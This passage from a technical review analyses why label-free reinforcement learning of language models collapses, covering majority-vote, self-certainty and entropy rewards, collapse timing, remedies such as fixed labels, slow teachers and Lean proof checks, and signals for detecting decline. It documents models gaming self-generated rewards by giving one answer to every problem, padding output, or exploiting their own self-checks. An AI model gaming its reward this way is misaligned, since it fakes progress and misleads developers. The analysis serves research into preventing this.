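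"Hitchhiking" in the title means that a trait spreads although the reward does not target it. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues, develops a similar framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, which measures the training pressures that make a trait more common. It predicts that, for the same amount of computation, more varied training favors strategies that work across many environments. The forum post *Physics of RL* gets a similar result from a toy model. Both support the general logic, though they study the spread of traits such as reward-seeking, not majority votes. The prediction matches Shafayat and colleagues' two runs, where training on a varied set of 17,398 problems led the model to give the same answer to every problem, while training on 30 AIME problems did not.

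The clearest evidence of a habit shared across problems comes from the 3-billion-parameter model in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*. On both the sucrose problem and one about a wheel slowed by friction, the model derived the correct result, which for the wheel was a maximum speed of $\tau_0/k$, but then gave 0 as its final answer. If the model had only become more confident in a common wrong answer to each problem, that would not explain why it replaced two correct results with the same number.

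Habits learned on one problem can also improve answers to others. He and colleagues trained a model separately on six problems where its most rewarded solution was usually wrong, and each run corrected its answers to two other problems. The model's most confident solutions to those two were already mostly right, so general sharpening was likely to help.

It remains unclear when the vote's errors begin to align. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* tracks them for only 20 steps, ending well before the point where longer runs collapse. Over nine of those steps, errors from different steps had an average cosine of 0.03, compared with 0.40 for the correct gradients. The errors accumulated slightly faster than a random walk would, but more slowly than the useful signal. That trend would not lower accuracy if it continued, so either the errors must become more aligned later or the useful signal must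 weaken.

### Labels that change with the model

A habit becomes much harder to reverse once it wins the vote. Suppose nine of 16 samples give the correct answer and seven give 1. The correct samples have an advantage of +0.88 and the others −1.13, so training on this problem still discourages the habit. If updates on other problems then change two of the nine correct answers to 1, the 1s get +0.88 and the correct answers get −1.13. A fixed label would keep rewarding the correct answer, but a recomputed label now rewards the habit, helping it spread.

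The same feedback helps early on. Shafayat and colleagues expect the vote to be a useful signal as long as it is more accurate than single samples. Newer votes can also include answers that the original model rarely found. At step 20 of the run in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, the original model's labels were right on 33% of problems and the current labels on 35%, yet the original model's labels delivered only 63% of the correct-answer update, against 98% for the current labels. But the vote's advantage disappears as the samples converge, because a vote among identical answers is no more accurate than any one of them.

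In *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Lin, Kuai and colleagues (2026) tracked individual problems through TTRL runs with three models. On two benchmarks combined, 21.6% of problems lost accuracy after starting out solvable, while only 0.7% went from unsolved to solved. For Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on MATH-500, the figures were 53.8% and 0.2%. On the problems that this model ended up getting wrong, the correct answer won about 58% of the votes at first but almost none by the last third of training.

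The Llama model's overall accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 43.9% to 52.1%, but it could not have exceeded 46.2% if every degraded problem had ended with no correct answers. Either many of these problems lost only part of their accuracy, or the score comes from an earlier checkpoint. The drop from 58% is also partly a result of selection, since Lin and colleagues chose those problems for their bad outcome. It still suggests that the majority answer changed on many problems. If training had only reinforced the initial majority answers, most of the problems that ended with a wrong majority should have started with one.

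The accuracy of the rewards can fall even when no label changes. In Zuo and colleagues' AIME run, most rewards were right at first only because the wrong answers were so scattered. If the samples for every problem converged on its initial label, all the samples on a problem with a wrong label would wrongly receive a reward of 1. Reward accuracy would then drop from 92% to 37%, the share of initial labels that were right. *CoVerRL* (2026) calls this loss of variety the "consensus trap", in which the model grows overconfident in systematic errors. A fall in reward accuracy therefore doesn't show that majorities are being overturned, but a fall in pseudo-label accuracy does.

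### Rare dissent and unanimous groups under GRPO

GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which strengthens whichever answer is most common. If a share $s$ of the samples match that answer, their advantage is $\sqrt{(1-s)/s}$ and that of the others is $-\sqrt{s/(1-s)}$. When only one of $n$ samples differs, its advantage is therefore $-\sqrt{n-1}$, or about −5.6 for a group of 32. This is the largest penalty possible in a group of that size, and if the label is wrong, the sample that receives it may be the last correct one.

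The division also changes how much each problem contributes to the batch. The average size of the advantages in a group is $2\sqrt{s(1-s)}$ with the division and $2s(1-s)$ without it. A group split 15 to 1 has 48% of the weight of an evenly split group with the division, compared with 23% without it. So GRPO keeps training the model on nearly settled problems for longer, including those that are settling on a wrong answer.

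The same penalty can hold back a shared habit while it is still rare. Without the division, the habit of answering 1 would gain $0.15\eta$ on the hard problem in the earlier example and lose $0.06\eta$ on the easy one. It would then spread if hard problems made up more than about 28% of the training set, instead of 38%. Normalization is harmful mainly after the wrong answer has taken the lead.

When all the sampled answers to a problem agree, majority voting gives no training signal. It therefore cannot correct the shared answer if it is wrong, or protect it from updates on other problems if it is right. The problem affects training again only when the sampled answers differ. *JURY-RL* (2026) plots the number of different answers per problem for Qwen3-1.7B-Base and shows that one answer quickly comes to dominate under majority voting.

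As easy problems become unanimous, the remaining signal might come increasingly from hard problems with bad labels. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* reports that on one set of 256 problems, the number with a wrong majority but at least one correct sample rose from 41 to 81 in 20 steps, partly because the model began to find correct answers it had missed before. The number with a right majority and at least one wrong sample stayed at 84. Yet the cosine between the majority-vote update and the correct-answer update improved from 0.90 to 0.97. The larger share of wrong votes did no harm there, as one would expect when the errors point in unrelated directions.

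The DAPO run collapsed without normalization, so normalization is not necessary for a collapse. In *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, leaving out the division barely changed how well the expected majority-vote update matched the correct one.

### Which observations separate the explanations

The three processes can all raise agreement while accuracy falls, but they leave different traces.

| Measurement | Different speeds only | Feedback within each problem | Habit shared across problems |
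|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the vote | Returns to its starting level or stays there | Changes, mainly where votes are close | Can fall even where majorities were large |
| Wrong final answers | Specific to each problem | Specific to each problem | Alike on unrelated problems |
| Problems outside the training set | No effect | No effect | Accuracy can fall |

By these criteria, different speeds cannot explain the results for the three Qwen models in *Co-rewarding*, whose votes became less accurate. Different speeds may contribute to milder declines that leave accuracy well above its starting level. For those declines, the equation has to describe types of problem rather than individual problems, so that practice on one hard problem affects others like it.

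Runs on a few problems, such as those on AIME 2024, look more like each problem settling on its own answer. Lin and colleagues' results could come from either kind of feedback, because they trained repeatedly on small benchmarks. They report whether answers were right, but not whether unrelated problems ended with the same wrong answer.

The DAPO collapse looks like a shared habit, because the model gave the same answer to every problem and its accuracy fell on problems outside the training set. Recomputing the labels could still have sped up the collapse, since the model already had the habit when it labelled each new problem.

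When Zhao and colleagues rewarded certainty, accuracy collapsed even with a frozen scorer, which does not change with the model. A fixed reward can therefore be enough to cause the collapse if one habit, such as padding, earns more on nearly every problem.

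## When the peak comes and what moves it

In published runs, the accuracy peak or the visible collapse comes anywhere from about step 10 to beyond step 1,000. Part of this spread arises because the amount of training in a step varies between runs. A step may cover 16 or 128 problems, with 8 or 32 samples per problem, and may include one model update or many.

### Steps, passes and samples

The table converts step counts from several runs into passes through the training problems and into samples, which are solutions generated for training. Some papers give the peak step and others only the step by which the model had collapsed, so the rows are not strictly comparable.

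| Run | Event | Steps | Passes | Samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, Qwen2.5-3B, self-certainty, MATH | Peak | 20 | 0.3 | 20,000 |
| Zhang and colleagues, Qwen3-4B, negative entropy, MATH | Peak | 60 | 1.0 | 61,000 |
| *Co-rewarding*, majority vote, MATH | Collapse before the end of the run | 170–220 | 2.9–3.8 | 174,000–225,000 |
| He and colleagues, 32 votes, DAPO | Collapse | Within 180 | 0.7 | 369,000 |
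| He and colleagues, 16 votes, DAPO | Collapse | Within 220 | 0.8 | 225,000 |
| He and colleagues, most stable settings, DAPO | Collapse | About 1,000 | 3.7 | 512,000 |
| Shafayat and colleagues, 32 votes, DAPO | Peak | 400–600 | 0.4–0.55 | 205,000–307,000 |
| Shafayat and colleagues, 32 votes, MATH | Collapse | About 1,500 | 2.0 | 768,000 |

The peak does not come after a fixed number of samples, steps or passes. Among the majority-vote runs, the number of samples at the peak varies least, by a factor of about four, while the numbers of steps and passes vary by a factor of nine or ten. But runs with equal numbers of samples have ended differently depending on how many problems they used, so the number of samples alone does not determine when a model collapses.

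A short run can easily end before accuracy falls. With eight samples per problem, He and colleagues found that majority-vote training produced a gain and stayed stable through one full pass of the DAPO dataset, about 270 steps. When they combined the most stable settings and kept training, the model collapsed near step 1,000.

The same problem affects the comparison of four training sets, in which each run made a single pass through its set. Accuracy fell in the runs on the two largest sets, which have about 40,000 and 56,000 problems, but held steady or rose in the runs on MATH and DAPO. At 64 problems per step, one pass takes about 125 steps on MATH and 875 on the largest set. The smaller sets may have looked safer only because their runs ended sooner.

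### Five rewards on one model

He et al. ran the broadest comparison of label-free rewards. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on DAPO with each of five rewards: majority voting, self-certainty, negative token entropy, average log-probability, and the probability of the whole solution. They tuned the settings separately for each reward and tested on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and AMC, with 32 attempts per problem.

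Early on, majority voting matched or beat training on correct answers. Accuracy then fell most slowly under majority voting and self-certainty, neither of which collapsed within one pass. Rewarding whole-solution probability led to very short answers, and the two entropy-type rewards led to repetition.

They also varied sampling temperature, mini-batch size, the KL penalty and the number of samples per problem, one at a time. Nearly every run eventually got worse. They conclude that the starting model, rather than engineering choices, determines when collapse comes.

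The paper's own results suggest that conclusion is too strong, at least when time is counted in steps. Majority-vote training of one model, Qwen3-1.7B-Base, collapsed within 20 steps with a mini-batch size of 1 and after about 1,000 steps with the most stable settings.

The fast and slow runs differ much less when measured in updates than in steps. At each step, the software samples solutions to 64 problems, splits them into mini-batches and normally updates the model after each mini-batch. A step therefore makes one update if the mini-batch holds 64 problems, and 64 updates if it holds one. Twenty steps of the fast run come to 1,280 updates, close to the 1,000 or so in the slow run. He and colleagues attribute the difference to stale rewards, because by the later mini-batches the model has moved away from the version that produced the samples. Staleness may well contribute, but the number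 of updates could explain most of the difference. That explanation can't be a general rule, though, because mini-batch size had little effect on self-certainty.

Temperature had a smaller effect. Under majority voting, temperatures of 0.6 and 0.8 made the pseudo-labels unstable early, while 1.2 kept training stable for longer but lowered the peak. A temperature of 1.0 was the best compromise. Training with the entropy and probability rewards also stayed stable for longer at 1.2.

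### The Model Collapse Step

If the starting model strongly influences the timing, we should be able to learn about the model from the timing. He and colleagues use the timing to predict how much a model would gain from ordinary reinforcement learning with correct answers. They train the model with majority voting until it collapses and record the Model Collapse Step, the step at which reward accuracy falls below 1%.

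Reward accuracy, the share of rewards that are right, falls this low only when the samples for nearly every problem agree on a wrong answer. With 32 problems and eight samples each, fewer than three of the 256 rewards in a step would be right. The measure therefore detects an almost complete collapse, which comes well after the accuracy peak.

He et al. list the Model Collapse Step as needing no correct answers. Their training doesn't use any, but their formula for reward accuracy compares every reward with the answer key. A developer whose problems have no known answers could therefore run the training but not compute the Model Collapse Step.

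They tested seven models from the Qwen, Llama and OLMo families and also measured each model's gain on AIME 2024 after one pass of DAPO with correct rewards. Models that took longer to collapse gained more. The number of steps before collapse predicted these gains at least as well as a common alternative, the gap between pass@256 and pass@1 before training. Changing the mini-batch size or the number of samples shifted the collapse steps but mostly preserved the ranking of the models.

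In the fastest version of the test, with a mini-batch size of 1, the seven models collapsed at steps 14, 19, 22, 112, 128, 172 and 195. He and colleagues estimate that these runs needed 1.19 billion tokens in total, compared with 6.66 billion for training all seven models on correct answers. The test is therefore useful for choosing between models when an answer key exists but computation is scarce.

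The evidence for its accuracy is weaker than the strong correlation suggests. The seven steps form two clusters, three below 25 and four above 110, so much of the correlation could come from the gap between clusters. The gains were also measured on a 30-problem test that some Qwen models had partly memorized. A model that has memorized part of the test might last longer and gain more without being a better starting point for learning new problems.

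### Which starting models last longer

He and colleagues compared 11 Qwen and Llama models under majority voting. Llama-3.1-8B failed by about step 40. Versions of it with extra mathematics training or fine-tuning on example responses lasted longer, and the instruction-tuned version lasted longest, but all of them collapsed.

The Qwen models varied more. Qwen2.5-1.5B's reward accuracy was near zero by step 200, while a model of similar size that DeepSeek had fine-tuned on reasoning examples stayed above 80% throughout. Qwen's own instruction-tuned version did no better than the base model, and both reached full agreement by about step 180. Further training before the label-free stage can evidently help a great deal, depending on the kind of training.

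A model that starts with higher accuracy can still collapse sooner. Qwen3-4B-Base collapsed well before Qwen3-1.7B-Base, although it started at 71.2% on MATH-500 in *Co-rewarding*'s tests, against 57.0% for the smaller model. In another pair of related models, the one with 8 billion parameters collapsed about 40 steps before the one with 3 billion. He et al. suggest that larger models exploit a noisy reward faster. In *R-Zero*, Huang et al. found instead that larger models generally peaked later, but their models wrote new problems in every round.

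He et al. argue that the deciding factor is whether a model's confidence matches its correctness. Two models with equal accuracy can differ in this. A model that spreads its mistakes over many answers gets the majority vote wrong less often than one that repeats the same mistake. This would explain why overall accuracy is a poor guide to when a model collapses, but the argument is somewhat circular when the main evidence for a good match is that the model took longer to collapse.

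Initial token entropy alone does not predict how training will go either. In the comparison of training stages, the base models started with higher entropy than the fine-tuned ones and collapsed sooner. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, higher entropy was associated with a larger early gain. These findings can both be true, since a model with more uncertainty has more room both to improve and to settle on wrong answers.

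### How many problems

The clearest controlled result comes from varying the number of training problems. He et al. trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on random subsets of DAPO containing 32, 128, 512, 2,048, 8,192 and 16,384 problems, using 600 steps of 32 problems for every run. Training was stable with 32 or 128 problems, but with 512 or more the reward rose as it became less accurate. Across three random seeds, the 32-problem run never collapsed and the 512-problem run always did.

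Each of these runs covered 19,200 problems, counting repeats. That meant 600 passes through the smallest subset, 37.5 through the 512-problem subset and 1.2 through the largest. Therefore, neither repetition nor the number of steps or samples caused the collapse.

Stability did not require correct labels. He and colleagues selected 32 problems where the majority answer was wrong but had more than 40% of the votes. After 100 steps, every pseudo-label was wrong, but accuracy on AIME 2024 and AMC still improved. They think training on a few problems changes the model only locally. After 600 steps on 32 problems, the KL divergence from the starting model was 0.057, about half the figure for 512 problems.

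Ding offers a more precise explanation. In a simplified model, each of $N$ problems has two possible answers, and the log odds between them are

$$z_i = u_i + \lambda v.$$

Here $u_i$ belongs to one problem, while $v$ affects all of them and could stand for a preferred number or answer format. The constant $\lambda$ sets the strength of this shared influence. With three votes per problem and a step size of $\eta$, the average change is

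$$\frac{dz_i}{dt} = \frac{\eta}{N}F(z_i) + \eta\lambda^2\langle F\rangle, \qquad F(z) = p(1-p)(2p-1),$$

where $p$ is the probability of one of the two answers and $\langle F\rangle$ is the average over all problems. The first term pushes each problem toward its own majority answer. It gets weaker as $N$ grows, because each problem receives a smaller share of the training. The second term pushes every problem toward the same answer and has no factor of $1/N$.

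If half the problems lean each way, $\langle F\rangle$ starts at zero, but random sampling soon moves it slightly away from zero. In this model, this small shared shift grows while the problems' leading answers have a probability below about 0.79 and shrinks once they are above it. A larger set of problems takes longer to settle, so the shift has more time to grow.

In Ding's simulations, collapse became likely when

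$$\lambda^2 N \ln\frac{F^*}{F(a)} > 2.6,$$

where $a$ is the starting size of the log odds and $F^* \approx 0.096$ is the largest value of $F$. With $\lambda = 0.1$ and a leading answer that starts at 62%, the formula gives a critical size of about 500 problems. If the leading answer starts at 73%, the critical size is about 4,500. Below that size, the problems settle before the shared shift can overturn them, so more training would not bring on the collapse.

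Experiments on a small Transformer, the type of network behind language models, partly supported the theory. Ding trained it to compare the sum of three digits with the sum of three others. Removing the shared influence prevented collapse in every run, and adding the influence back made collapse return. The theory's quantitative forecasts did poorly. Predictions based on the network before training were right in 71% of cases, no better than always predicting collapse, and a network that the theory rated as safe collapsed in 17 of 42 runs. One reason is that the network's shared influences changed during training.

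Ding did not test pretrained language models, and the theory conflicts with one result from such models. Raising the temperature made collapse more likely in the small Transformer, because it made the answers less certain, but it delayed collapse in He and colleagues' runs.

### Harder problems

Problem difficulty also affects the timing, although its effect is hard to separate from that of the number of problems. Shafayat and colleagues think their model declined sooner on DAPO than on MATH because, when problems are hard, it is easier to abandon the mathematics and give the same answer every time than to learn to solve them.

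Their experiment on the easiest third of DAPO separates the two factors better. That subset has about 5,800 problems, more than ten times the size at which He and colleagues always saw collapse, yet accuracy did not fall. The two studies used different models, but the comparison suggests that easier problems delay the decline even when there are many of them.

Difficulty alone is not enough to cause collapse either, as the 32 problems with wrong majority answers show. The risk seems to come from training on many problems on which the model is undecided.

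### Votes, learning rate and the KL penalty

Results differ on whether more votes help. In He and colleagues' runs, training collapsed within 180 steps with 32 samples per problem and within 220 with 16, while runs with eight or fewer stayed stable for the whole pass. The entropy and probability rewards followed the same pattern. But Bai and colleagues found that more votes delayed collapse, and in Ding's simulations more votes somewhat raised the critical number of problems.

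The result from He and colleagues fits the equation for problems that settle at different speeds, in which a larger vote makes the peak come earlier. But their larger votes also meant larger training groups, and under GRPO a larger group increases the penalty on a single sample whose answer differs from the rest. An experiment that varied only the number of votes and kept the number of training samples fixed could separate these effects.

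The best direct evidence on the learning rate comes from Zhao and colleagues' self-certainty runs on Qwen2.5-7B, where tripling it turned a lasting gain into a brief one. A comparison between papers suggests that a higher learning rate also makes majority-vote runs collapse sooner. On MATH, *Co-rewarding* used a peak learning rate of $3\times10^{-6}$, and its majority-vote runs collapsed within about 220 steps. Shafayat and colleagues used $10^{-6}$, and their runs lasted about 1,500 steps. Both used the optimizer AdamW, which makes the size of each update roughly proportional to the learning rate, so a threefold difference in learning rate is too small to explain the gap alone. The models and batch sizes also differed.

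A KL penalty has done little at the strengths tested. In experiments by He and colleagues, a coefficient of 0.005 delayed the majority-vote collapse by about 40 steps and made training more erratic. The penalty prevented collapse only when the reward was self-certainty.

A penalty this small still lets training multiply the odds of the rewarded answer by $e^{1/\beta}$, where $\beta$ is the coefficient. At $\beta = 0.005$, that factor is about $10^{87}$, so the penalty can slow the change in the model's answers but hardly limits how far they change. Limiting the factor to ten would take a coefficient of about 0.43. An answer the model initially gave 0.1% of the time could then reach only about 1%, which would prevent collapse onto an answer that was initially rare. It would also limit useful learning, since a correct answer that started at 30% could not go above 81%.

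### Easier problems and fixed labels

Shafayat and colleagues describe training on easy problems as curriculum learning, although their model never moved on to harder ones. They chose the easiest third of DAPO either by the share of the starting model's attempts that were correct, which requires an answer key, or by the share that agreed with the majority answer, which does not. Training on either subset prevented a decline over three passes, and held-out accuracy reached about the same level as with training on all of DAPO with correct answers. The same subsets worked for Qwen3-14B-Base.

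Experiments have shown only that this remedy postpones the decline. Shafayat and colleagues warn that the model could still collapse with more training. Most sampled answers to the easy problems soon matched the majority answer, which left the model little to learn from. That would slow both useful learning and the development of a harmful habit. Ding suggests starting with problems the model is confident about, or training on small chunks, but has not tested either.

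Fixing the pseudo-labels in advance changes the incentive. Shafayat and colleagues stored majority votes from the original Qwen2.5-Math-7B and trained on those labels throughout. Training was much more stable than with votes updated during training, and accuracy was comparable. A model that always answers 1 gets an average reward of 1 with updated votes, but only 0.03 with stored labels if 3% of them are 1.

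Fixed labels therefore remove the reward for giving one answer to everything, however long training lasts. The model can still learn the wrong labels, so accuracy could still fall after many passes. Freezing also doesn't protect training on certainty rewards, which collapsed even with a frozen scorer.

### A slow teacher and reworded problems

*Co-rewarding* is designed to keep some of the benefit of updated labels without taking them from the model being trained. In one version, the labels come from a majority vote over answers from a second copy of the model, called the teacher. After each step, the teacher's weights move toward those of the model being trained, by about 1% of the difference at the start of training and almost none of it by the end.

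This version stayed stable on both MATH and DAPO-14k (the English part of DAPO), where ordinary majority voting and the certainty rewards collapsed. With Qwen3-8B-Base trained on DAPO-14k, it reached 80.6% on MATH-500 and 94.0% on GSM8K, compared with 78.0% and 88.4% for a completely frozen teacher. The moving teacher's labels became more accurate during training, while the frozen teacher's stayed about as accurate as at the start.

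The runs were too short to tell whether a slow teacher removes the decline. They lasted 170 to 220 steps on MATH and 300 to 330 on DAPO-14k. Under the published schedule, the original model makes up about 23% of the teacher after 300 steps, and updates from the second half of the run make up only about 24%. If the model in training had begun to go wrong late in the run, the teacher would barely have reflected it.

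The schedule stretches with the length of the run. After 3,000 steps, almost nothing of the original model would remain in the teacher, and about 93% of the teacher would come from the second half of the run. A longer run would therefore test a much less independent teacher.

Another version of *Co-rewarding* uses two wordings of each problem. A larger model, Qwen3-32B, rewrites the problem in a new setting with the same answer, and the majority answer to each wording becomes the label for the other. This makes it harder for the model being trained to earn a reward by reacting to a particular phrase. It doesn't prevent the model from earning rewards by answering 0 to everything, since its answers to the two wordings would still agree.

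The results fit that weakness. Training on reworded problems stayed stable on MATH but collapsed on DAPO-14k, so rewording at most postponed the decline. The scores of Qwen3-4B-Base on GSM8K after DAPO-14k training show how much the choice of method mattered:

| Source of the labels | GSM8K accuracy |
|---|---|
| Model's own majority vote | 64.1% |
| Majority vote on the other wording | 75.9% |
| Slow teacher | 91.9% |
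| Slow teacher and other wording | 90.5% |
| Correct answers | 85.1% |

Training on correct answers came third on GSM8K but did best on MATH-500, scoring 83.6% compared with 79.2% for the combined method. A high GSM8K score therefore does not show that the labels were as good as correct answers.

### Discounting weak majorities

*RESTRAIN* (2025) makes the reward depend on how strong the majority is. If the most common answer has fewer votes than a set threshold, every sample gets the same small penalty. Otherwise, training uses each distinct answer as the label in turn and combines the resulting updates, with weights that depend on each answer's votes. Another weight can reduce the influence of a whole problem.

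In the earlier example about the divisors of 72, five samples answered 10, two gave the correct answer, 12, and one answered 6. Suppose that five votes are enough to pass the threshold and that each answer's weight equals its share of the votes. The wrong answer's advantage, for 10, then falls from +0.77 to +0.29, and the correct answer's rises from −1.29 to −0.42. The update is smaller but still favors the wrong answer. With a threshold of six, the method would penalize all eight samples equally, including the two correct ones.

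Discounting weak majorities can give the model time to improve on other problems before training reinforces a wrong label. But it cannot remove the cause of the decline, because a wrong answer with a large enough majority passes any threshold. For example, a model that gave the same answer to every problem would have a unanimous majority on each one.

### Checking answers from outside the vote

He et al. also tested a reward based on the model checking its own work. They trained two Qwen3 base models on 4,000 Countdown puzzles, which require combining given numbers to reach a target. Solutions are hard to find but easy to check. Each model judged whether its own expressions met the rules.

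Validation accuracy was higher than with average log-probability as the reward, and it did not collapse within the run. Reward accuracy dropped around step 200 as the model began to exploit its own checking, then recovered and stayed above 0.5. Although 0.5 is only chance level, the share of truly correct solutions kept rising. The smaller base model succeeded with only one of two checking prompts, while its instruction-tuned version succeeded with both. A model that learns to exploit its own check could still lose accuracy later.

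*JURY-RL* uses Lean, a program that checks formal proofs, to decide whether to reward the majority answer. Samples that gave this answer earn the reward only if Lean verifies it. If the check is inconclusive, the method ignores the majority and assigns substitute rewards that average to zero, so popularity alone does not earn an unproved answer any reward. Training was more stable than with the other label-free rewards and reached results comparable to training on correct answers.

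Of these remedies, the proof check addresses the cause of the decline most directly. A model that answered 0 to everything would earn the verified reward only on problems where 0 is correct, however long it trained. This protection depends on translating each problem into Lean correctly, because a valid proof of the wrong statement would still earn the reward. It also covers only answers that Lean can verify. Where proofs are rare, most of the training signal has to come from the substitute rewards, and a stable run on provable problems would not show how the method behaves in those cases.

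## Detecting the decline without correct answers

A developer who trains a model on unsolved problems can log every solution, token probability and version of the model, but can't determine its accuracy from these records alone. For example, a model might give the same answer in every sample for each of 100 chemistry questions that nobody has answered, and later experiments could confirm 90 of those answers or only 10. The model's outputs would be identical in both cases, so any formula based on them would give the same accuracy estimate, which would be off by at least 40 percentage points in at least one of the two cases.

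Trends are just as ambiguous. If the majority answer changes on ten of the 100 questions during training, the changes could all be corrections or all be new mistakes, so accuracy could have risen or fallen by ten points.

Mathematics is a partial exception, because the answer follows from the problem. A proof checker like the one in *JURY-RL* can separate right answers from wrong ones, but it does this by adding information the model's outputs do not contain.

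### Why accuracy estimates need assumptions

*Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) proves a general version of this limit for classifiers, which sort inputs into fixed categories. The proof assumes that we know everything about one labelled population, including how labels depend on inputs, but only the inputs of a second population. We can then determine an arbitrary classifier's accuracy on the second population if and only if our assumptions leave just one possible relationship between that population's inputs and labels. Therefore, no single method of estimating accuracy works for every kind of change between populations.

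For example, suppose half of all emails used to be spam, and 80% of spam contained a link, compared with 20% of other mail. Half of all emails therefore contained a link. Now 74% do. If links are still as common within spam and within other mail as they were, the share of spam must have risen to 90%. If instead an email with a link is still spam 80% of the time, and one without a link 20% of the time, the share of spam is 64.4%. A filter that marks everything as spam is 90% accurate in the first case and 64.4% accurate in the second, and the unlabelled emails are consistent with both cases.

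Garg and colleagues also offer a practical estimator, Average Thresholded Confidence. It uses labelled data to set a confidence threshold so that the share of examples below it equals the classifier's error rate. The estimated error on new, unlabelled data is the share of examples below the same threshold. Across image and language benchmarks, the estimates were two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods.

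That success is unlikely to carry over to label-free training. In Garg and colleagues' setting, the classifier stays fixed while the data change. In label-free training, the model itself changes, and training directly raises the confidence score. For example, if a model starts with 60% accuracy and its agreement rate is above 0.5 on 60% of problems, the threshold is set at 0.5. After a collapse like the one on DAPO, the samples agree on every problem, so the estimated accuracy would be 100% for a model that answers 1 to everything.

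### Seven signals and their assumptions

The usual warning signals track signs of harmful training instead of estimating accuracy. Each works only if its assumption about those signs is true.

| Signal | Calculation | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Jump in reward | Change in average agreement or certainty between checks | Real learning is gradual, but shortcuts spread suddenly |
| Token entropy | Average uncertainty about the next token | Entropy stays within a familiar range while the model reasons well |
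| Response length | Average number of tokens, and the share of solutions that hit the limit | Shortcuts change how much the model writes |
| Distance from the starting model | KL divergence between the current and starting models | Useful learning needs only small changes |
| Agreement with the starting votes | Share of problems whose majority answer is still the original one | The original votes were mostly right |
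| Agreement between runs | Share of problems on which two separately trained models give the same answer | Separate runs make different mistakes |
| Variety of final answers | Entropy of the answers pooled across problems | Different problems mostly have different answers |

The Model Collapse Step is not on this list because computing it requires an answer key.

### Reward, entropy and length

A high reward is a poor warning of falling accuracy because it also occurs in stable runs, such as Shafayat and colleagues' runs on the easiest third of DAPO and on AIME 2024. When He and colleagues trained on the 40 problems of AMC 2023, agreement and accuracy both rose and then stabilized.

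A sudden jump in agreement is more informative, but in Shafayat and colleagues' full DAPO run it coincided with the fall in accuracy, so it would have confirmed the collapse without warning of it in advance. Agreement also rose quickly on the easier problems before it levelled off, which could set off an alarm based only on how fast agreement rises.

Token entropy can move in either direction. In experiments by He and colleagues, it fell faster under majority voting than under training on correct answers, even while the two methods produced similar accuracy. An alarm set only for low entropy would have missed the DAPO collapse, in which near-random text raised entropy. On the easier problems, entropy did not rise sharply and the responses stayed reasonable.

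With certainty rewards, tracking entropy gives little information beyond the reward, since training lowers entropy by design. High entropy also doesn't guarantee good results. When He and colleagues raised the sampling temperature to 1.2 under the self-certainty reward, entropy stayed high but accuracy was lower than at 1.0.

Tracking response length reveals failures that shorten answers or fill them with repetition, as happened with the probability and entropy rewards in He and colleagues' comparison. It is less useful for majority voting and self-certainty, which changed the writing less obviously.

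Response length can also change abruptly. *When Should the Teacher Move?* (2026) studies self-distillation, in which a model learns from an earlier copy of itself rather than from a vote or certainty reward. In one run, the average response grew from about 2,555 tokens at step 87 to 6,690 at step 88, then stayed near the 8,192-token limit. Accuracy was tested only at the end of the run, so the jump could have come before or after accuracy began to fall.

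A change in length can also be a good sign. Solutions got longer in Intuitor's main runs, while Qwen3-1.7B's got shorter, which let the model finish within its token limit. The share of solutions that hit the token limit is worth logging alongside average length, because an average near the limit cannot rise much further.

### Distance from the starting model

The KL divergence from the starting model is easy to estimate during training. Shafayat and colleagues do it by comparing the probabilities that the two models assign to the same sampled text. If $\rho$ is the starting model's probability divided by the current model's, the estimate is

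$$\rho - 1 - \log \rho,$$

which is zero when the probabilities are equal and positive otherwise. In the DAPO run, its average per token rose sharply just as accuracy began to fall. On the easier problems, it stayed far below that level, though slightly above the level in training on correct answers. This separates the two runs better than the level of agreement does, but again there was no measured lead time.

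In principle, the divergence also limits how much accuracy can have changed. If $D$ is the KL divergence over complete solutions to a set of problems, Pinsker's inequality gives

$$|\text{change in accuracy}| \le \sqrt{D/2}.$$

A divergence of 0.02 means that accuracy on those problems has changed by at most ten percentage points. This limit holds whatever the correct answers are, so it does not conflict with the two-worlds argument, which rules out knowing the level of accuracy or whether it rose or fell.

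The bound is rarely useful for long solutions, because $D$ adds up over the tokens. An average of 0.001 per token over 1,000 tokens gives $D = 1$, which means accuracy could have changed by as much as 71 points. In practice, the divergence is useful as a warning only when compared with that of other runs, and somebody must already know which of those runs went well.

### Agreement with the starting votes

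The developer can get a more useful bound by storing the starting model's majority answer to each problem in a fixed set and later counting how many have changed. If 5% have changed, majority-vote accuracy on that set has risen or fallen by at most five points. The accuracy of single attempts could have changed more, because the share of attempts that give the majority answer can change even when that answer stays the same.

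A drop in agreement with the starting model's majority votes would reveal a model that gives one answer to everything. If that answer were 1, and the starting majority answer was 1 on 3% of the problems, agreement would drop to 3%. But agreement also falls when training corrects mistakes. In the 20-step run from *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, at least 12% of the votes on the hardest problems changed, and vote accuracy on those problems rose by about seven points.

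The signal misses the opposite case, in which training reinforces the model's original mistakes. In one of He and colleagues' tests, with votes over 1,024 samples, the majority answer never changed in 200 iterations. If such an answer is wrong, agreement with the starting vote stays perfect while the correct answer disappears from the samples.

The choice of problems to check also matters. He et al. kept one set of majority-vote rewards fixed for 1,024 small updates. The reward reached 1, so the model had learned the labels completely, but accuracy on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and AMC dropped to zero. An alarm based only on the training problems would have missed this drop, so the fixed set should contain problems that the model never trains on.

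Shafayat and colleagues used the starting model's votes as training labels, not to detect a decline in accuracy, so their experiments don't measure how early the votes could reveal one.

### A precedent from image classification

Researchers had already found a similar rise and fall in the accuracy of image classifiers. *The Entropy Enigma* (Press, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues, 2024) studied Tent, a method that adapts a trained classifier to new, unlabelled images, such as blurred or noisy ones, by lowering the entropy of its predictions. Accuracy improved at first but declined after many more updates, and the turning point depended on the images.

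Press and colleagues adapted a standard classifier, ResNet-50, for up to 50,000 iterations and examined its embeddings, the lists of numbers with which it represents images internally. They tracked two quantities for 16 broad categories:

- **Clustering.** The silhouette score is high when embeddings form tight, well-separated groups. It rose in more than 98% of cases, both while accuracy was improving and while it was declining.
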